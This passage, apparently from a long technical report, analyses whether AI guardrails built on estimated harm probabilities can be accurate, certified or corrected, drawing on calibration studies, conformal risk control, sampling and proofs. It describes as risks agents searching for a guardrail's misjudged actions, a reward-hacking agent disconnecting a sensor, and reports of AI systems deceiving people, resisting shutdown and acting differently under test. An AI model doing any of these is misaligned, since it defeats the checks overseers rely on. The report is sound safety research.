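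Applying any of these methods to a guardrail has another obstacle. A program can check whether an answer names a certain chemical or whether a certain token ranked first, but it can't count the cases in which the estimator is badly wrong without the correct probabilities, which nobody has for realistic questions. Developers could use questions with known answers, but then the forecast would only cover questions of that kind.

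### Networks that classify harm

Guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard already do a job similar to a guardrail's. They classify a user's request or a language model's answer as safe or harmful, and they output a probability that a developer can compare with a threshold. But this is the probability that a human labeller would call the text harmful, not the probability that harm follows in the world.

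*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration varied with the language model that had written the answer. Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and these are the prompts on which a guardrail most needs to be accurate.

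The same pattern appears in simpler classifiers. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested image classifiers on pictures with increasing blur, noise and other distortion. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. Good calibration on ordinary test images usually didn't carry over to distorted ones.

A classifier can become badly calibrated when harm becomes more or less common, even if harmful cases look the same as before. Suppose that one action in 1,000 in the training data was harmful, and that an estimator perfectly calibrated on such data outputs 1% for a certain kind of action. In deployment, it monitors an agent that causes harm with one action in ten. The odds of harm before looking at the action are now 111 times higher, so by Bayes' rule the odds after looking at it are too. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 1.1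 to 1, so the probability should be about 53%. The estimator would still output 1%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action.

A classifier overestimates risk when harmful actions are rarer in deployment than in its training data. If half of its training examples were harmful, but only one action in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, it should output 0.1% where it now outputs 50%. This may be common, because developers often train classifiers on a higher proportion of harmful examples than they expect to see in use. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but they still make a guardrail's probabilities unreliable as measurements of risk.

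### Comparing the errors with what a guardrail needs

For moderate risks, current networks may already be accurate enough to help. A system that forecasts about as well as a superforecaster can often tell a 1% risk from a 30% risk, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold needs little more than that. But the smallest calibration error in the Kalshi study was 0.12, more than twice that threshold, so a guardrail that subtracted the error from its threshold as a safety margin would block everything. Since calibration error is an average, the error on some questions was probably larger.

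The gap is much wider for severe harms, where a system that takes a million actions a day may need to keep the probability of harm below 10^-8 per action.

| Measurement | Error | Rarest events it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | Log loss about 0.025 nats above professionals on yes-or-no questions | A few percent at best, with 99 questions |
| Kalshi questions | Calibration error of 0.120 to 0.395 | About 1% at best, with 300 questions |
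| Jones and colleagues | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time | The worst query in 90,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | Better than a constant guess | 10^-9, for exact outputs of small models |

The entries for the forecasting contests follow from the rule of three. If none of 99 events happened, the upper bound on their probability would still be about 3%. ForecastBench is larger, with about 3,000 resolved market questions, and the market's price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100% on about half of them. If none of those 1,500 resolved against the market, the bound would still be about 0.2%.

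The log loss limit for ruling out one badly misjudged action in a million was about 6 × 10^-6 nats. The difference between the bots and the professionals on yes-or-no questions was about 4,000 times that, and nobody knows how far the professionals were from the true probabilities. The Metaculus confidence interval is also several thousand times too wide to detect an error as small as the limit.

The two rare-event studies come closest to the accuracy required, but neither measures the probability of harm. A tenfold safety margin would cover most forecasts in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but up to 28% might be too low by more than a factor of ten. Wu and Hilton reached the right range of probabilities by choosing events that a computer can check billions of times.

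A network trained to approximate a posterior might do better, because its training targets the probabilities themselves, but the tests against exact answers covered only small problems. Checking its estimates directly at a limit of 10^-8 would take about 300 million cases without harm, roughly 100,000 times the number of resolved market questions on ForecastBench.

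## Can an imperfect estimate be corrected or certified?

Nobody can check a network's smallest estimates directly, so developers would like a guarantee that holds even if those estimates are inaccurate. They could set the guardrail's threshold using cases with known outcomes, correct the estimates by sampling at run time, or look for a mathematical proof. They could also leave a wide margin and have the system abstain in uncertain cases.

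### Setting the threshold on held-out cases

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common version, in which we train the model on part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. For a 95% guarantee with 999 held-out cases, we take the 950th smallest error and extend the range that far on either side of each new prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors. The range therefore contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, however bad the model is.

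This isn't much use for rare harms. If one action in 1,000 causes harm, always answering "no harm" is right 99.9% of the time, which meets a 95% guarantee.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to limit an average loss. For a guardrail, the loss can be 1 when it allows a harmful action and 0 otherwise. Suppose we have 1,000 held-out actions, 40 of them harmful, and want at most 1% of all proposed actions to be both harmful and allowed. For each possible threshold, we count the harmful held-out actions the guardrail would allow, add one, and divide by 1,001.

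| Threshold on the network's estimate | Harmless actions allowed, of 960 | Harmful actions allowed, of 40 | (Harmful allowed + 1) / 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 700 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 820 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 940 | 15 | 1.6% |

The highest threshold that meets the target is an estimated risk of 2%. The actual risk of an action with that estimate doesn't have to be 2%, because the procedure uses the estimates only to rank actions.

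The proof depends on the added one. Suppose we already knew the outcome of the next action and included it with the other 1,000. The highest threshold that met the target on all 1,001 would let harm through on at most 1% of them. The next action is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the chance of harm getting through on it would also be at most 1%. The real procedure counts the next action in advance as a harmful one that gets through, so its threshold is never higher than this one and the same limit holds.

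Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a network that marks polyps in medical images. They used 1,000 images to set the threshold and 781 to check it, aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

This is consistent with the theorem, which averages over possible held-out sets as well as future cases. A developer has only one held-out set, and the actual rate depends on which set it is. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of that rate across held-out sets. With 1,000 cases and a target of 1%, about 7% of held-out sets would lead to a threshold that lets harm through more than 1.5% of the time.

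*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a mobile phone. A network scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke, and the procedure sets the score above which the agent has to stop. The loss is zero for every blocked action, so the procedure bounds the share of all proposals that are both harmful and allowed. The paper describes this as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but that share can be higher. If only one proposal in five were allowed, a 1% bound would permit up to 5% of the actions that run to be harmful.

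The procedure also needs a huge held-out set to certify that harm is very rare. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) point out in *G-CARB* that, because of the added one, no threshold meets a target below 1/(n + 1) with n held-out cases. A target of 10^-8 per action would take about 100 million cases with known outcomes, and the guardrail couldn't allow a single harmful action among them. Direct testing needs a similar number, 300 million harmless trials.

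Yu and colleagues also found that limiting the share of harmful steps in an episode may not reduce the number of episodes that end in harm. They replayed runs of two language-model agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. A baseline that limited the share of harmful steps stayed within its budget, but at three of the four reported settings, episodes ended in harm as often as with no guard (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). One harmful step in a 20-step episode counts as only 5%. Calibrating on whole episodes kept the average harm within budget, though at strict budgets the guard stopped almost every episode.

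The next action also has to resemble the held-out ones. In the table, a threshold of 2% lets through 9 of 40 harmful actions, or 22.5%. If an agent proposed harmful actions ten times as often, the guardrail would let harm through on about 9% of proposals instead of 1%. An agent that searched for misjudged actions would get even more harm through. Some conformal methods adjust as outcomes come in. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that one of them restored the average rate on business data from the COVID-19 period, but made the predictions substantially less informative. Adjusting after each failure also doesn't help when a harm must not happen even once.

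### Why individual contexts are harder

Barber and colleagues illustrate the weakness of an average with the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's predictions might be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

A guarantee for each individual context would prevent this, but Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that no method can provide a useful one without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, the range would have to be infinitely long on average for almost every context, except those with a positive chance of recurring exactly. This is because finite data can never rule out something unusual in one exact context.

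They then considered a weaker goal, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. This is hardly any easier, because no method does essentially better than running the ordinary procedure with its error rate multiplied by δ. Guaranteeing a 1% error rate for every group as small as one case in 10,000 would therefore require a target error rate of 10^-6 across all cases, and at least a million held-out cases.

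*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves the result closest to the guardrail's problem, which concerns ranges for the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as harm. Suppose a method's ranges contain the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. Barber shows that, if contexts never repeat exactly, the ranges must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. This sets a minimum average length that more data can't reduce. If every action carries a 0.1% risk, the ranges must be at least one percentage point long on average, ten times the risk. If every action carries the corroded tank's 30% risk, they must be at least 92 percentage points long on average.

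The reason is the same ambiguity that makes loss curves hard to interpret. If contexts never repeat, a world where every action has a 0.1% risk produces the same kind of data as one where one action in 1,000 is certain to cause harm and the rest are safe. A method that assumes nothing has to allow for both. A Bayesian estimator can give a narrower answer only because its prior assigns one of the worlds a much lower probability. That assumption is reasonable for steel tanks, but the guarantee then depends on it.

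Weaker guarantees exist for groups that developers name in advance. The method in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) achieves the chosen rate within each named group, even if the groups overlap, and can do the same for a list of possible shifts in the mix of contexts. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that developers rarely know which shifts to expect, and reports that the method's prediction sets were significantly larger than necessary.

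*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) sets a separate threshold for each type of field in an AI agent's commands. For example, untrusted text may be harmless in the body of an email but should never determine the recipient. With a single threshold for the whole command, a low average error across the many harmless fields can hide an error in the one that matters. Setting thresholds for named groups is an improvement, but as with multicalibration, an agent can still exploit any pattern outside those groups.

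### Sampling at run time

If the network gives roughly the right probabilities to theories, a computer can correct the remaining error by importance sampling. It draws theories from the network and weights each one by prior × likelihood / q, where q is the network's probability for that theory. Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs.

Suppose that after two steady readings the network gives "corroded" a probability of 1% instead of 5.9%. Its estimate of the harm probability would be 1.3%, but the posterior predictive is 2.7%. Among 10,000 draws from the network, about 9,900 are "sound" with a weight of 0.512 / 0.99, or 0.517, and about 100 are "corroded" with a weight of 0.032 / 0.01, or 3.2. The "corroded" draws have a total weight of 320 out of about 5,440, which is 5.9%, so the corrected harm probability is 2.7%. The correction doesn't require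 the sum over all theories, because it divides by the total weight of the draws.

Markov chain Monte Carlo gets the same answer by moving from theory to theory. The computer holds one theory, draws another from the network, and switches if the new theory has a higher weight. Otherwise it switches with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, which is 16% for a move from "corroded" to "sound". In the long run, the share of time it spends on each theory equals that theory's posterior probability.

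Both methods become exact with unlimited samples if the network gives every theory with a positive posterior some chance of being sampled and the computer can calculate each sampled theory's prior and likelihood. The sampled theories' weights don't depend on the proposed action, so the computer can reuse them until new data arrive. Bengio made run-time correction part of the proposal in February 2024 and compared it to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which refined its network's judgement of a position by searching through possible continuations.

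This method can fail when the sample misses an important theory. Theories A and B from the earlier example explain the data equally well. The action is safe under A and has a 40% chance of causing harm under B, so the correct probability of harm is 20%. But the network gives B a probability of 10^-9, so if the computer draws 10,000 theories, they will almost certainly all be A.

| Diagnostic | Result when every draw is A |
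|---|---|
| Effective sample size (how many equally weighted draws the sample is worth) | 10,000 out of 10,000 |
| Variation among the weights | None |
| Confidence interval for the harm probability | Zero width, at 0% |
| Agreement between several chains that start from the network's draws | Perfect |

Every diagnostic gives the best possible result, but the estimate is wrong by 20 percentage points. Such diagnostics compare the draws with each other, so they can't detect a theory that is missing from all of them.

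After a billion draws, we would expect to have drawn B once, with a weight of 10^8. That equals the combined weight of all the A draws, so the estimate would be the correct 20%. But there is a 37% chance that a billion draws contain no B, which would make the estimate 0, and an 18% chance that they contain exactly two, which would make it 27%. The estimate would become stable only after about 100 billion draws.

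The error has a provable limit if the posterior never exceeds the network's probability by more than some factor M. Each step of the chain described above then multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/M. If M is 100, a thousand steps would be plenty. For theory B, M is 500 million. Developers don't know M, and to calculate it they would have to find the theory that the network underrates most, which is the missing theory. They could start some chains from theories that people have written down, in line with Bengio's remedy for missing modes. A chain that started at B would stay there for about a billion steps and would obviously disagree with the others.

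Run-time sampling can therefore turn a mediocre approximation into an accurate one, but it makes a missing theory much less likely to matter only when another source already suggests that theory.

### Proving a bound

Proofs have an advantage over sampling because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. An unreliable network can search for a proof, and a simple program can check it.

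Dalrymple and colleagues' framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model. For the tank, the world model could be the corrosion theories and their posterior probabilities, and the specification could be that no proposed filling has more than a 5% chance of causing a rupture.

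Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers run from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 6 is probabilistic inference that converges with unlimited computation, and level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time. Level 9 is a bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold within the world model. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A neural network that approximates a posterior fits level 6, since nobody has a formula for its error after a given amount of training.

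Bengio went further in the February 2024 post, suggesting that a network could construct a proof that no theory's posterior probability times its harm probability exceeds the threshold, for example through a "branch-and-bound certificate". Branch and bound divides the theories into groups, or branches, and calculates an upper limit on this product for each. If the limit is below the threshold, the branch needs no further checking. If not, the computer splits the branch and repeats the calculation on the smaller branches.

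Suppose that 1% of the prior in the tank example is reserved for unexamined theories, all in a branch about faulty welds. After two steady readings, the branch has at most 1.9% of the posterior, even if every weld theory predicted the readings perfectly. Posterior times harm probability is 1.8% for "corroded" and 0.9% for "sound", so the computer has proved, without examining any weld theory, that no theory's product exceeds 5%.

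After six steady readings and six drops, that limit rises to over 99%, so the verifier needs to know something about the whole branch. If every weld theory treats the readings as independent, each with the same chance of being steady, then none can give this sequence a probability above 0.5^12, and the branch's share is at most 4.8%.

In this approach, the network only has to suggest useful places to split. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false certificate. The certificate still applies only to the posterior, so it doesn't protect against misleading data.

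Branch and bound also works poorly when the theories are arbitrary computer programs. No algorithm can determine how every program will behave, so some branches may never close. A verifier would face the same obstacle in the factoring example, where the proof requires the factors.

Researchers have made progress on narrower problems by verifying properties of neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked safety properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units that could be active or inactive, so there were up to 2^300 combinations to rule out. They also proved that such verification is NP-complete in general, so, as with inference in Bayesian networks, there is probably no method that is efficient in every case. Later tools, many of them based on branch and bound, have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, compared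 with many billions in large language models. These tools usually verify that tiny changes to the pixels of a given image can't change its label.

The larger difficulty for harm estimation is choosing a property to prove. Proving that the output is within a factor of ten of P_n for every input would require a usable formula for P_n, which is the sum that nobody can calculate. A verifier might instead prove that higher pressure never lowers the estimated risk of a rupture, which would rule out some absurd mistakes but would not show that the estimate is accurate. The certificate in Bengio's post avoids the problem because it is a proof about the theories instead of the network.

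Dalrymple works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. The programme planned to develop a mathematical language for world models and specifications, train AI systems to produce proofs in it, and test the results in areas such as electricity grids. Engineers already have good models of electricity grids, so success there would be only indirect evidence that the approach would work for an agent acting in the open world.

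Even a perfect proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For an AI system that takes a million actions a day, a 99% chance of meeting the specification all day requires an ε of about 10^-8. The network would have needed the same accuracy without a proof, so the proof moves the requirement to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

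Some people argue that the world is too complex for such models. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is somewhat persuasive, but a safety proof needs a model that covers every harmful side effect in a form a verifier can use, while a plan needs a model only of the things it depends on.

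### Margins and abstention

A guardrail can also block more actions to allow for errors it can't correct. Additive margins fail for rare harms, so the margin has to be a ratio. The more harmless actions have estimates just below the original threshold, the more of them the margin blocks. In the table of 1,000 held-out actions, lowering the threshold from 2% to 0.5% blocks six more harmful actions and 200 more harmless ones.

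A guardrail has to block the largest share of harmless actions when it can't tell them apart from harmful ones. Yu and colleagues prove that if a share p of identical-looking proposals is harmful and the target harm rate is α, the guardrail must block at least 1 − α/p of the harmless ones. With p at 10% and α at 1%, it must block at least 90% of them.

A better estimator leads to fewer unnecessary interventions, and in favourable conditions they can be rare. On 150 harmless phone tasks, CORA intervened unnecessarily 0.42% of the time. On a set of 20 other harmless tasks, the guarded agent completed eight, while one of the unguarded agents, AutoGLM, completed six. But if a system took a million actions a day, unnecessary interventions on 0.42% of them would produce about 4,200 approval requests a day, and people are unlikely to read that many carefully. The safety benefit was also unclear.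 On 150 harmful tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM with no guard, though CORA did intervene correctly on far more of the tasks.

Abstaining can be dangerous. Suppose pressure is building in the plant. Venting gas has a 5% chance of injuring someone, and doing nothing has a 20% chance. A guardrail with a fixed threshold of 1% blocks the venting. The rule in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues compares the two options, so with accurate estimates it would allow the venting, which lowers the log-odds of harm by about 1.6. But suppose the designers add a tenfold safety margin to the odds of harm from acting. The venting then appears to raise the log-odds by about 0.7, and a guardrail that permits a rise of at most 0.5 blocks it, so the margin leaves the plant with a 20% risk of injury instead of 5%.

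Conformal risk control fails in the same situation. Its proof assumes that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss, which is false if stopping can cause harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They fix this by assigning each threshold the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. A case in which stopping causes harm then counts against every threshold, so ten such cases among 1,000 rule out a 1% target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can still hold without the assumption if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that removing any one held-out case barely changes the result.

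When doing nothing is dangerous, engineers usually design a fallback. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a contract for industrial control systems that names a fallback policy and the permitted error rate. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot handling a bottle switches to a second controller when its next movements are likely to cause a spill. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose backup system has to meet fewer safety rules under weaker assumptions about the road. Monitors switch the car to the backup if the main system's assumptions are about to fail.

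A fallback helps most when its safety is easy to establish in advance, as with a car that can pull over. For an agent that manages a company's finances or a hospital's drug supply, the safest fallback may change from hour to hour. The guardrail would then also need a harm probability for each possible fallback, estimated by the same network.

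## Why might more compute make the estimator safer when it makes agents more dangerous?

A fallback policy needs harm probabilities from the same network that the rest of the design uses, so the proposal depends heavily on that network getting better. Bengio expects more compute to improve it, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe more compute makes agents more dangerous.

More compute can have both effects because the estimator and the agent are trained toward different targets. Developers can't write down everything people want, so they train an agent on a reward that approximates it. Suppose an agent at the chemical plant earns a point for every tank it fills without a logged rupture. A weak agent earns points by filling sound tanks. A stronger one may learn to also earn points by disconnecting the pressure sensor and filling corroded tanks. More optimisation makes the agent more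 likely to find actions that earn reward but go against what people want.

The estimator's training objective is lowest when the network outputs P_n for every query. The prior and the data fix P_n in advance, so the network has nothing to exploit in its target. Bengio and colleagues argue that this turns the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem, which more compute helps with.

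More compute makes the estimator safer only if training doesn't miss an important theory and the objective doesn't reward the network for what happens after it releases a prediction. Bengio gave an extreme example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. A predictor that learned to maximise its future accuracy might lie to obtain more computing power, or kill everyone because an empty world is easier to predict. Such a predictor would be an agent with a bad goal. His design therefore scores the network only on how well it explains past data.

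### Reward over-optimisation

The best measurements of the first pattern come from language models. Developers commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the language model's answers to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

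One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed the formula

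d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, for example, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and then falls. The small reward model's own score continues to rise, so developers who watched only that score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true reward rose and fell in a similar way, but the formula has ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to higher true rewards, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

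Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward.

The 2022 experiments left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) answered this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on the divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the average gain in true reward is at most

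σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the minimum is there because each comparison provides little information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. No method can do better than choosing the best of those 2pM answers, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average.

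The experiment testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew in proportion to √(ln M), plus a constant. For the smallest reward model, this formula had an R² of 0.992 and one using ln M had 0.990, so the experiment can't distinguish the two for that model. The differences were statistically significant for the larger reward models. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse.

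Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow like ln(pM). Since K is about ln n − 1 for best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidate answers. Increasing search faster than that risks over-optimisation. The returns are small. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

The worst case would be an agent whose errors are catastrophic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, much as stopping at the peak does in the 2022 curves. The paper acknowledges that most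 known cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what people wanted, are benign, and that changing the objective typically fixes them. The argument therefore depends on whether the conditions describe real agents.

### Larger models did not always behave worse

Gao and colleagues also optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was almost the same too, although they had expected the larger model to over-optimise much faster. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers.

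In the 2024 study of direct methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which can make an answer look better than it is. Correcting the objective for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

So the danger in these experiments came from the amount of optimisation against a fixed reward, and model size by itself mattered little. The evidence is thin, because the 2022 comparison included only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards. A larger model may also be able to carry out strategies that a smaller one can't, such as tampering with a log, and a test that scores single answers would not reveal that ability.

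Bengio and colleagues cite reports of current AI systems deceiving people, resisting shutdown or changing their behaviour when they recognised a test. These reports are alarming because recognising a test is a capability. But they don't show the effect of compute alone, since newer systems also differ in their training data, safety training and the tasks people give them.

### The optimiser's curse

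An agent that searches for actions that pass a guardrail tends to exploit the estimator's errors, even if the estimator has no goals. The best-looking of many options tends to be one whose estimate was too favourable, an effect that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Suppose every action has the same P_n of 10^-4, and the network's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction (the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ln 3). The table shows what happens if an agent picks the action with the lowest estimate.

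| Actions compared | Typical understatement of the winner's risk | Safety margin that covers the winner 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 | 35 times | 110 times |
| 100,000 | 120 times | 300 times |

A tenfold margin would usually be enough for an agent that compares ten actions, but not for one that compares a thousand. From the first row to the last, though, the number of actions the agent compares grows 10,000-fold, while the required margin grows only tenfold. If errors are like this, a guardrail can keep up with an agent through fairly small increases in its margin.

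The table assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, but the missing mode in the earlier example made the network understate the risk by a factor of 500 million. No practical margin would cover that, and a wider search is more likely to find an action whose risk is understated that badly.

Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary noise is only part of the problem. They consider a reward model whose score equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average has an expected true reward only one point above average. But the expected true reward still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline in true reward they observed. Either the noise had a different distribution, or the optimisation found answers for which the relationship between score and reward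 no longer held.

The same example shows why a posterior is a good target. Someone who knows that the variances are equal can halve each answer's distance from the average score. The corrected score is the expected true reward given the evidence, so choosing the answer with the highest corrected score causes no disappointment on average. Aouad and colleagues use a general version of this fact in their proof. If the score is the exact expected reward given the data, then for any selection rule that uses only the data, the average reward equals the average score of the selected options.

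The same is true of harm. If a network output P_n exactly, and an agent chose among a million actions using only the same data, the chosen actions would cause harm as often as the estimates implied, on average over worlds drawn from the prior, as with the posterior predictive for the tanks. This is probably the best argument for Bengio's claim, because it means that an exact estimator would withstand any amount of this kind of search.

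However, the agent must have no relevant information that the estimator lacks, which is a demanding condition. The agent in the factoring example violates it because it knows the factors of the number it builds. The proof by Aouad and colleagues also assumes that the list of available options reveals nothing about their true rewards. When estimating harm, that assumption would be false if a harmful agent wrote the list.

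### Convergence without steady improvement

Even without an agent searching for errors, more data or compute can make the estimator worse before making it better. Bengio and colleagues say that the network's error rate "need not decrease monotonically at finite data or finite computation". They were writing about deducible statements, but the same is true of uncertain ones.

Consider again theories A and B, where the action is safe only under A and P_n is 20%. The training stages below are hypothetical.

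| Stage of training | Average excess loss on all queries | Estimate for this action | Excess loss on this action | Guardrail at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no useful knowledge | 0.2 | 50% | 0.19 | Blocks |
| Middle, has found only A | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.3 | Allows |
| Late, has found A and B | Almost 0 | 20% | Almost 0 | Blocks |

Between the early and middle stages, the average loss falls by 95%, but the estimate for this action becomes much worse. The early network blocks every action, so nobody would deploy an agent constrained by it. The middle network is more dangerous because it is accurate enough for people to trust.

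Bengio and colleagues prove that if the network converges to P_n, and a guardrail using P_n keeps the total risk below the chosen limit, then the trained system's risk also converges to a level below that limit. They call this a fallback for readers who doubt their main theorem, which concerns whether training could produce a network that systematically understates harm. The main theorem is meant to cover every step of training, because the network might become dangerous before it reaches P_n. Developers always stop at some intermediate step, so the fallback alone doesn't establish whether their network is safe.

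More compute can also lead to an accident by making the estimate correct. A network too weak to interpret gauge readings might output 6.8% for every tank, the probability implied by the prior, and a guardrail at 5% would block the filling. After two steady readings, a better network would output the exact probability, 2.7%, and the guardrail would allow the filling, which is less safe if the tank is corroded.

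### The race between search and error

The agent also gets more compute, and it can use it to consider more actions. Let f be the share of candidate actions that are harmful but pass the guardrail. If the agent considers N independent candidates, the probability that at least one of them is harmful and passes is

1 − (1 − f)^N

When f is 10^-4, the risk is 0.1% for 10 candidates, 9.5% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 100,000. While the risk is small, it is roughly N × f, so it shrinks only if f falls faster than N rises.

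Suppose the agent starts with 1,000 candidates and f starts at 10^-6, which gives a probability of 0.1%. Then both the agent and the estimator get 1,000 times as much compute, and the agent uses it to consider a million candidates.

| Effect of each tenfold increase in compute on f | f at the end | Probability that a harmful candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 1.25 × 10^-7 | 12% |
| Falls to a tenth | 10^-9 | 0.1% |
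| Falls to a hundredth | 10^-12 | 0.0001% |

In the first row, the estimator improves throughout, but the system still becomes about 100 times more dangerous. Nobody has measured which row is realistic. Scaling laws for language models are not encouraging, because in the original Chinchilla fit, ten times as many parameters cut the part of the loss that depends on network size by slightly more than half. But f could fall faster or slower than the average loss.

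The formula also gives only the probability that a harmful candidate passes the guardrail. Whether the agent then chooses it depends on the agent's preferences. Suppose f is 10^-4, almost all other candidates pass, and the agent takes the passing candidate with the highest reward. It then chooses a harmful candidate only if none of the others that pass has a higher reward.

| How the agent's reward treats harmful candidates | 10 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
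|---|---|---|
| The same as the others | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Always above the others | 0.1% | 99.995% |

In the first row, the agent's search adds no risk because its reward is unrelated to harm. In the second row, rewards follow a bell curve and harmful actions have a modest advantage, perhaps because shortcuts save time. Extra search then multiplies the risk by about 15. The last row describes an adversary. More compute therefore makes the agent much more dangerous if its reward favours harmful actions, which tends to happen when a flawed reward is over-optimised.

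Even the first row's 0.01% is far above the limit of 10^-8 per action for a system that takes a million actions a day. The guardrail therefore needs a very small f whether or not anyone is searching for its errors.

### Cautious bounds, extra checks and a stronger guardrail

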